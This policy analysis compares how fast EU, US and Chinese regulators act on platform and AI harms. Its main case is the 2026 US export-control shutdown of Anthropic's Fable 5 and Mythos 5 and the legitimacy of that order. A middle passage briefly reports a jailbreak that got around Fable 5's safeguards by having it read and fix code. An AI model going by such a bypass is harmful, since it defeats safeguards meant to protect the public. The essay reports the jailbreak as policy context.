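In the WhatsApp case, Ireland took about two years to investigate and produce a draft decision. Eight other authorities objected, and the dispute extended the case into September 2021, more than eight months after the draft. A central regulator that did not need their agreement could have avoided much of that last delay, but not the first two years. Other authorities also saw Ireland's proposed fine of at most €50 million as too lenient, and Ireland raised it to €225 million after the Board told it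 to reassess the penalty.

The Commission faced no such veto in its case against X, but still took two years to impose a fine. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024, seven months after opening the case, and fined the company 17 months later. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that one breach concerned X's blue checkmark, which misled users about which accounts were verified. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because X had a right to see the evidence and reply. The Commission also argues that it must prepare decisions carefully enough to survive in court.

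National authorities can be faster than both systems if they do not have to wait for one another, as in the example of five agencies. France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after receiving the first complaints. It could act alone because it found that Google had no lead authority in the EU, as the company's Irish office did not yet control the data use in question.

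Political pressure may also have slowed the Commission. TRT World's *EU hits X with $140M fine, risking possible US backlash* reports that US Vice President JD Vance attacked the fine before the Commission announced it, and that the Trump administration accused the EU of singling out American companies. The Commission denied this. It said little in public even after the decision. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that a committee of the US House of Representatives was the first to release the decision's text. The Commission's caution is consistent with political pressure having caused the delay, but does not prove that it did.

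The GDPR's system is also exposed to pressure, because it gives many of the largest cases to Ireland, a small country that relies heavily on the companies involved for jobs and tax revenue.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, predicted in December 2025 that later decisions would take less time than the X decision, which took two years. The Temu case took 19 months, but the AliExpress case took 28. The Commission may have a modest advantage in finishing cases, particularly because it can overrule national objections, but it has completed too few to show that the advantage is large.

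### Deadlines for data protection cases

The EU has responded to complaints about slow GDPR cases by setting time limits instead of moving the cases to the Commission. Law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises the main steps in the new regulation:

1. The authority that receives a cross-border complaint must send it to the likely lead authority within six weeks.
2. In a complex case, the lead authority has three months from accepting responsibility to send the others a summary of the main issues.
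3. The other authorities have four weeks to comment, or six in complex cases.
4. The lead authority must produce a draft decision within 15 months of accepting responsibility. It can extend this once, by 12 months, in exceptional cases.

Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. Sharing the main issues early should help, because authorities can raise disagreements before the investigation is finished. In the WhatsApp case, authorities raised formal objections only after two years of work.

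The time limits cover only the draft decision, so a dispute among authorities can still add months afterwards. A late decision also remains valid, as with the FDA's review targets, so an understaffed authority has only a limited reason to hurry. A court can, however, consider the delay if a complainant sues. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case.

The reform has itself been slow. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, it was proposed in 2023 and published on 12 December 2025. It covers complaints from 2 April 2027, so the 15-month limit will not expire for any complaint until summer 2028, ten years after the GDPR took effect.

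### From a decision to a remedy

A fine does not immediately make users safer. Consumer groups complained about Temu in May 2024. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that investigators working for the Commission then bought products from the site, and that a very high percentage of the phone chargers they tested failed basic safety standards. The Commission fined Temu in May 2026 and backed its improvement plan in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). That was 29 months after the complaint. Temu objected that the decision relied on its 2024 risk assessment and did not reflect its current systems. Slow enforcement can also mean that a regulator penalises practices that have already changed.

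The Commission can act much faster when a company can remove the problem by switching off one feature. In April 2024 it opened a case against TikTok over a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and agreed in August never to bring them back in the EU. Changing how a platform recommends videos or sells advertising costs the company far more, so it has more reason to fight.

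On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes millions of such advertisements, which had appeared on Europeans' screens billions of times. Earlier that week the Commission had closed a separate case after Meta promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content. Such settlements can help users sooner than a disputed fine, provided the Commission checks that the company keeps its promises.

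## Since 2024, have AI rules for frontier models moved faster than rules for everyday uses?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets rules for both general-purpose AI models and high-risk AI systems. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, which are used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or policing, or as safety parts of regulated products. American states have passed separate laws for frontier models and for everyday uses.

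The table shows how long each rule took, or will take, to start applying, measured from the law's entry into force in the EU or the governor's signature in the United States.

| Rule | Aimed mainly at | Became law | Duties begin | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: eight banned practices | Everyday uses | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 |
| EU: general-purpose models | Frontier models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 |
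| EU: labels for chatbots and deepfakes | Everyday uses | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | Everyday uses | August 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 40 |
| EU: high-risk systems in products | Everyday uses | August 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 48 |
| EU: ban on AI-made intimate images | Everyday uses | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 |
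| California: SB 53 | Frontier models | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier models | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 |
| Colorado: algorithmic discrimination | Everyday uses | May 2024 | January 2027, under a replacement law (originally February 2026) | 31 |

All three sets of frontier rules took about a year or less. The rules for everyday uses took between four months and four years, and they include the slowest cases but also two of the three quickest.

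### The EU timetable

The 12-month figure overstates how quickly the EU acted on frontier models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate developers, order changes or fine them until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU had planned to start the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems on the same day, 2 August 2026, so the original timetable gave the frontier rules a one-year head start during which nobody could enforce them. In July 2026, the EU passed an amendment that widened the gap by another 16 months.

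Frontier rules look faster when measured from the date lawmakers took up each problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The high-risk rules will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

The two sets of rules also treat older products differently. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the rules for them take effect, until someone significantly changes their design. A company could release a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies to private employers for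 years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

The delay therefore postpones protection by 16 months and also lets every system that companies release in those months claim the exemption. Many will lose it, since software makers update their products often. But the risk of losing it gives a company a reason to leave a flawed design alone.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

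According to the amendment's preamble, the delay happened mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as quality criteria for training data, and standards specify how companies can meet them. Without standards, each company must work out what will satisfy a regulator, and regulators may disagree.

Each EU country had until 2 August 2025 to name an authority to enforce the rules and another to approve the bodies that certify products. By mid-June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Twelve had partly met the requirement, and six had named neither.

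Countries that gave the work to one body were not clearly quicker than those that divided it. Cyprus and Ireland were both among the nine, although Cyprus had put a single commissioner in charge of everything and Ireland had divided enforcement among 15 existing bodies. Austria, Belgium and Greece were among the six that had named nobody.

The larger problem was that the EU needed 27 governments to be ready, so the slowest ones determined how long all of them waited. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, but the high-risk rules will start no sooner there than in Austria.

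The lack of national authorities cannot explain the whole delay, though. These authorities also enforce many of the labelling rules, which require chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI and publishers to label deepfakes. Yet the EU let those rules start on time, apart from a four-month grace period for adding machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that effective enforcement will depend on governments naming and funding their authorities. The missing standards were probably the greater obstacle, because a company can label a chatbot without much technical guidance, but showing that a hiring program meets the high-risk rules is much harder.

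The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI much faster than it had written them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the proposed amendment to 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun. The approaching start date gave lawmakers a strong reason to finish.

The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when standards were ready, but law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text uses fixed dates. Fixed dates help companies plan and prevent slow work on standards from delaying the law. But if the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will again have to decide whether to postpone the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the high-risk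 rules are too demanding for companies. If so, better standards would solve only part of the problem.

### More power for the AI Office

The amendment that delayed the high-risk rules also moved supervision of some everyday uses from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a developer sells a chatbot based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. If an unrelated company builds a hiring program on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the hiring program. National authorities also still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and policing, regardless of who made the model.

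For the AI systems it oversees, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, order access to the system and make the company's promises legally binding. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators. The office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. Separately, developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

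Centralisation means the AI Office doesn't have to negotiate with 27 national authorities, but it stops those authorities from acting alone. France was able to fine Google within eight months under data protection law because no other authority was leading the case. If a French authority suspected that a developer's chatbot broke the AI Act, it would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the office could take up to four months to say whether it would.

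The office may also lack the staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amendment promises the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Gardhouse and colleagues see limited resources and divided enforcement as particular weaknesses for regulating AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. If an agent causes harm, the fault may lie in the model, in the software that another company built around it, or in how a customer used it.

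Fines on model developers are unlikely to come soon. The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, even though it can now impose penalties. The Commission's three fines under the Digital Services Act came 19 to 28 months after it opened each case. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would end between March and December 2028, after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems had begun to apply.

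### American states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Newsom signed it. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the legislative session, so this speed had little to do with frontier risk. The state's record on everyday uses is mixed. SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, took effect on the same day. But Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that he also signed a delay to the state's AI Transparency Act, a law on labelling AI-generated content that was due to start in January 2026.

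New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53, and both laws put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the RAISE Act will take about four times as long to go from signing to taking effect. According to law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and an amendment she had negotiated became law in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

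In return for the wait, New York may be able to update its rules more quickly. Its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation, whereas California's legislature would usually have to pass another bill. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The two states address the same risk in much the same way, yet their timing differs by nine months for reasons unrelated to the type of harm.

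Colorado was slower. In May 2024 it passed a law requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The law was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that offers weaker protection. The new law is due to start in January 2027, so people in Colorado will have waited at least 31 months. A court order has also paused enforcement.

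### Light duties and heavy ones

The frontier rules that passed easily mostly require disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law sets no safety standard that the plan must meet. A developer that already publishes a technical report with each model can include the required information there. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, are also small for such companies. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

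The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's first law imposed much heavier duties on many more companies. Sorting the cases by both the weight of their duties and the type of harm gives a clearer pattern than sorting by type of harm alone.

| | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
| **Everyday uses** | EU labelling rules began on time | The EU postponed its high-risk rules; Colorado postponed and then replaced its 2024 law |

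SB 1047 and SB 53 are the most useful pair to compare because they had the same sponsor, went to the same governor and dealt with the same type of harm. SB 1047 would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models and required developers to build safeguards against catastrophe. It would also have required developers to be able to switch off models under their control, and let the Attorney General hold them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

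In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only large and expensive models and didn't take into account whether they were used in risky settings or for critical decisions. But he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and doesn't take those uses into account. Its lighter duties are a better explanation for his change of mind. The extra year of preparation may also have helped, since Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto and SB 53 follows their report.

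Lobbying fits this explanation. Olson's theory predicts that a handful of rich AI developers will organise well against rules that cost them a lot. They had less reason to fight SB 53, and one of them, Anthropic, supported it. Even so, opponents got legislators to raise the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and to narrow some categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually cause harm.

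The number of companies a rule covers matters less on its own. The EU's labelling rules apply to a very large number of businesses and still started on time, probably because labels are cheap. A rule's total cost depends on both how many companies it covers and how much each must do. The high-risk rules cover many companies and require a lot from each, as did Colorado's first law.

Two cases do not fit this pattern. California delayed its AI Transparency Act, although labelling is a fairly light duty. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule, although developers of the most capable ones must not only disclose information but also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Most of these developers had signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, so they were not waiting for standards as makers of high-risk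 systems were. They also deal with one regulator that already exists. A heavy duty can start on time if it applies to few companies and someone has worked out the details.

### Quick action on everyday harms

The EU's quickest rules for everyday uses are bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight that began in February 2025, including those on social scoring and on software that reads workers' emotions. A ban needs fewer standards than a rule on how to build a safe hiring program. It also costs the economy little if few respectable businesses depend on the practice.

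The ninth ban shows how a visible scandal can speed up regulation. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexualised images, some possibly of children, appeared on the platform and raised concerns about its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July the EU adopted a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban is due to take effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the investigation opened.

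This ban is not especially light. It covers general image generators as well as apps designed for the purpose, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the maker has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Yet the EU moved faster on this than on other everyday harms, and it was also the easiest to see. Victims can recognise themselves in the pictures and voters readily understand the harm, whereas job applicants may not know that a biased program has marked them down.

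The Commission used the Digital Services Act, rather than the AI Act, for its investigation into X. American officials have also relied on older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

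The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began its own inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not have to wait for a new AI law or rule.

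Like other after-the-fact enforcement, these older laws are weak against hidden discrimination and against a catastrophe that has not happened. But they can apply to what developers tell the public about frontier risks. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and a company that misdescribed its safeguards could be guilty of deception. SB 53 goes further and specifically forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

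## What does a government give up when it acts on a frontier risk within hours?

The US Commerce Department also relied on an older law in June 2026, when it forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline in a single evening. American agencies often take years to write a contested rule. The department acted much faster, but it published neither its evidence nor its standards, and even people who wanted the government to have this power objected to how officials used it.

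### Three grounds of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the basis on which people accept a regulator's authority. In his work on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say in a decision, and output legitimacy on whether the decision solved the problem. In 2013 the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials made the decision, including whether they were open, consistent and accountable.

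Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other. People may accept a central bank they did not elect if it keeps prices stable. A good process can't make up for a policy that fails or that nobody wanted, but a corrupt or secretive process can make people doubt a policy that would otherwise have satisfied them.

### An order in one evening

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability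 to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around some of those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

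The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

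Commerce could act this quickly because it didn't need a new rule. Export controls let the government require a licence for sending sensitive technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreigner inside the country counts as an export too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Congress has also exempted export controls from notice and comment.

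Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

### Was the order necessary?

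One official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Digital Today reports that, before the order, the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told them the flaw was not serious.

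The government was worried about more than the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If officials believed that a hostile government could be using the model, waiting for a full investigation would have seemed reckless. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the logic as stopping the possible export first and settling the technical argument afterwards.

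Anthropic disputed both the danger and officials' account of the negotiations. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic never refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026), and the company says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and says the vulnerabilities the model found were minor and already known.

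Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but most of these models were on the market, so anyone could repeat the test. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, notes that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. This evidence strongly counters the concern about the jailbreak, but it doesn't address the suspicion about China, which was about who could use Mythos.

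Anthropic had also helped to create the alarm by saying that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the company had written the government's case for it. But officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no developer can currently build. Applied consistently, that standard would have kept every leading model off the market.

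### Judging the order

The order had some input legitimacy, because voters had elected the president and Congress had passed the export control statute in 2018. It is much less clear that Congress meant the statute to cover a service like Fable 5, whose users send questions and get answers without ever receiving the model itself. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". If Congress never gave Commerce this power, the statute adds little to the order's input legitimacy.

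Its throughput legitimacy was weaker. The letter gave no details of the threat and stayed secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. The letter cited a rule about military and intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Officials were also competing over who was in charge. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a deepening clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved.

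The secrecy was especially damaging because the administration was already fighting Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to bar the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged that label in court. This does not prove that the June order was a punishment. Amazon, which raised the alarm, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had a lot to lose from a shutdown, so its warning was probably sincere. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether officials would have treated a company they liked the same way.

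Whether the order was sensible depends partly on when one judges it, because testing can change the estimated risk. Suppose each day without Fable 5 costs its users $20 million, and officials see a 5% chance that the jailbreak would let attackers do $1 billion of damage a day. The expected damage is $50 million a day, so switching the model off is sensible. Now suppose two days of testing lower the estimated chance to 0.1%. The expected damage falls to $1 million a day, and each further day offline costs users $19 million more than it saves. If the shutdown lasts 19 days, the last 17 waste $323 million.

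The figures are invented, but they show that a government can be right to act on an alarm that turns out to be false and still be wrong to let the shutdown continue. Tests can't always rule out a dangerous ability, but officials needed to know whether other models could already do what Fable 5 had done, which is much easier to check. Talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, even though senior Anthropic engineers had come to Washington.

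The order produced some benefits. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. If attackers could do the same things with other models, the filter adds little security. The company's promise of earlier and wider government testing could be worth more, but it built on nearly two years of voluntary cooperation, so the government might have obtained it without a shutdown.

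Acting this quickly may also do long-term harm. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information about their models if disclosure can trigger enforcement. Amazon might hesitate to report another flaw to an official. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build its own AI.

On the public evidence, the shutdown caused a large disruption for a small gain in security. The suspicion about China could change that assessment, but the government has not released the evidence for it. Schmidt's point about process applies here. Even if the order prevented a serious attack, the government will get little credit for it while it keeps its reasons secret.

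### Requests and secret rules

The government soon influenced another release without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at around 20 companies, all approved by the government. The administration cleared a broad release 12 days later, on 8 July.

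This was much less disruptive than the Fable 5 shutdown, because nobody yet depended on GPT-5.6. That difference, rather than favouritism, could also explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that resisted, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Legion Legaltech, an American company, sued over the Fable 5 controls within two weeks, whereas OpenAI had agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 and there was no order to challenge.

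Agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House briefed a handful of companies on it instead of publishing it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the briefings largely left out open-source developers. A large company that knows the rules can plan its releases around them, which gives it an advantage over small rivals that have to guess what the rules are.

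The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in September. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it withheld all 30 remaining records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

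The government has some reasons for secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it would not want to share with other countries. It also suggests that officials are probably not hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar observation but draws a harsher conclusion, that no company can know how to comply if the administration does not know what would satisfy it.

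Neither reason requires the government to hide everything. De Mooy (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026) points out that the government published the key lengths that made encryption products subject to export control, but kept its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the number of reviews and their results.

The framework also has weak input legitimacy. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the executive order told agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentioned no other outside group. Developers have essential knowledge, but the hospitals, banks and universities that lost Fable 5 without warning also had a stake in the rules.

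Many of these critics accept that a government needs some power to stop a release, so the disagreement is mostly about how the government should use it. De Mooy calls review before release reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent process set out in law.

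### China's rules for generative AI

A government can also write general rules quickly, as China did for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on 11 April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. It took comments for a month and issued the final rules with six other agencies in July, and they took effect on 15 August. By contrast, EPA's rules on toxic air pollution typically took years.

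The agencies changed the draft after the comment period. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer could do. In the final version, the agencies asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They also exempted research and products that companies do not offer to the Chinese public. The agencies were therefore able to act quickly and still use consultation to correct at least one unworkable demand.

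The rules have less legitimacy on other grounds. Chinese citizens cannot vote out the government that wrote them, and companies have little hope of overturning them in court. The rules also require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so they protect the Communist Party's control of information as well as public safety.

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation of technology companies tends to swing between lax and harsh. Officials leave an industry alone while its growth pleases the country's leaders. When the leaders signal displeasure, agencies compete to show loyalty and often go too far, because neither courts nor the press can easily restrain them. Once the economic damage becomes clear, the leaders change course. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the share offering of the finance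 company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. A broad crackdown on technology companies followed, and the government began to ease it in 2022.

In a later article on AI, Zhang describes China's rules as lenient in practice because the government wants its companies to lead the field, and warns that lax enforcement could allow a serious accident. Events up to early 2026 fit the description of leniency. China required labels on AI-generated content from September 2025, but the cabinet's legislative plan for that year dropped a comprehensive AI law that had appeared in the two previous plans. The government had not turned harshly against AI companies by then, so that part of the theory remains untested for AI.

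American policy in 2026 followed a similar pattern. The administration had opposed regulating AI, then abruptly shut down two models and restored them less than three weeks later. When a government has no settled rules, its policy depends heavily on what alarms its leaders at the time. But Americans could sue over the Fable 5 order, demand the records and vote against the president's party five months later. Those checks may not have shortened the shutdown, but they make it harder for one emergency order to turn into years of arbitrary control.

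### Does procedure add legitimacy?

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks American lawyers greatly overestimate how much procedure adds to a government's legitimacy. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), he argues that people accept a government mainly because it seems capable, informed, prompt and fair. An agency that answers every public comment but takes ten years to limit a poison is not prompt, and the people harmed in the meantime have little reason to value its thoroughness. Extra steps also favour whoever gains from delay, often the industry that the agency regulates.

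OSHA's slow work on silica dust supports Bagley's argument because, by the agency's estimate, the new limit would have prevented hundreds of deaths in each year it was delayed. Procedure also doesn't guarantee a balanced hearing when companies can afford many more lawyers and consultants than the people breathing the dust can.

Defenders of procedure reply that it catches errors and limits abuse. Both arguments apply to the Fable 5 order. An outside test might have shown within days that other models had the same abilities. Published criteria would have made it harder for the administration to single out a company it disliked, and would have helped officials prove that they had not done so.

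Evidence also suggests that people care about procedure for its own sake. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who thought officials had treated them fairly were more willing to accept the officials' authority, even when the decision went against them. But fair treatment mostly meant a chance to explain and an honest hearing, which can take minutes, so the findings do not show that people would value another year of written comments.

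The dispute is easier to settle one safeguard at a time, because some safeguards delay an emergency order much more than others. The table gives estimates of how each would have affected the Fable 5 case.

| Safeguard | Delay before the order | Likely effect on the Fable 5 case |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons sent with the order | Hours | Anthropic could have answered the specific concern at once |
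| Independent test within days of the order | None | A much shorter shutdown, if the jailbreak was the main concern |
| Notice to Congress within 48 hours | None | Outside scrutiny, but no automatic end to the shutdown |
| Expiry after 30 days unless renewed | None | None, because the controls lasted 18 days |
| Public comment before the order | Months | Too late to stop an attack |

The Atlantic Council proposed the notice to Congress and the 30-day expiry, and it also wants a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before any shutdown. That requirement is sensible for a jailbreak that only unlocks what weaker models can already do, but it would be too strict for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the government would have to wait until the harm had begun. A shorter expiry, perhaps seven days, would let officials act on weaker evidence and then require them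 to find better evidence or lift the order.

De Mooy proposes a similar time limit for reviews before release. If the time runs out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. This is safer than the automatic approval that nearly let thalidomide onto the American market, because officials could still block a release. But they could do so only if they had a legal power that clearly covers AI models, which several bills in Congress would create.

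Of the safeguards in the table, only public comment would defeat the purpose of an emergency order, but a government can consult the public on its criteria before an emergency. The executive order allowed 60 days to write the framework, which was enough for a month-long comment period like the one China held in 2023.

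## Can one regulator look after both kinds of harm?

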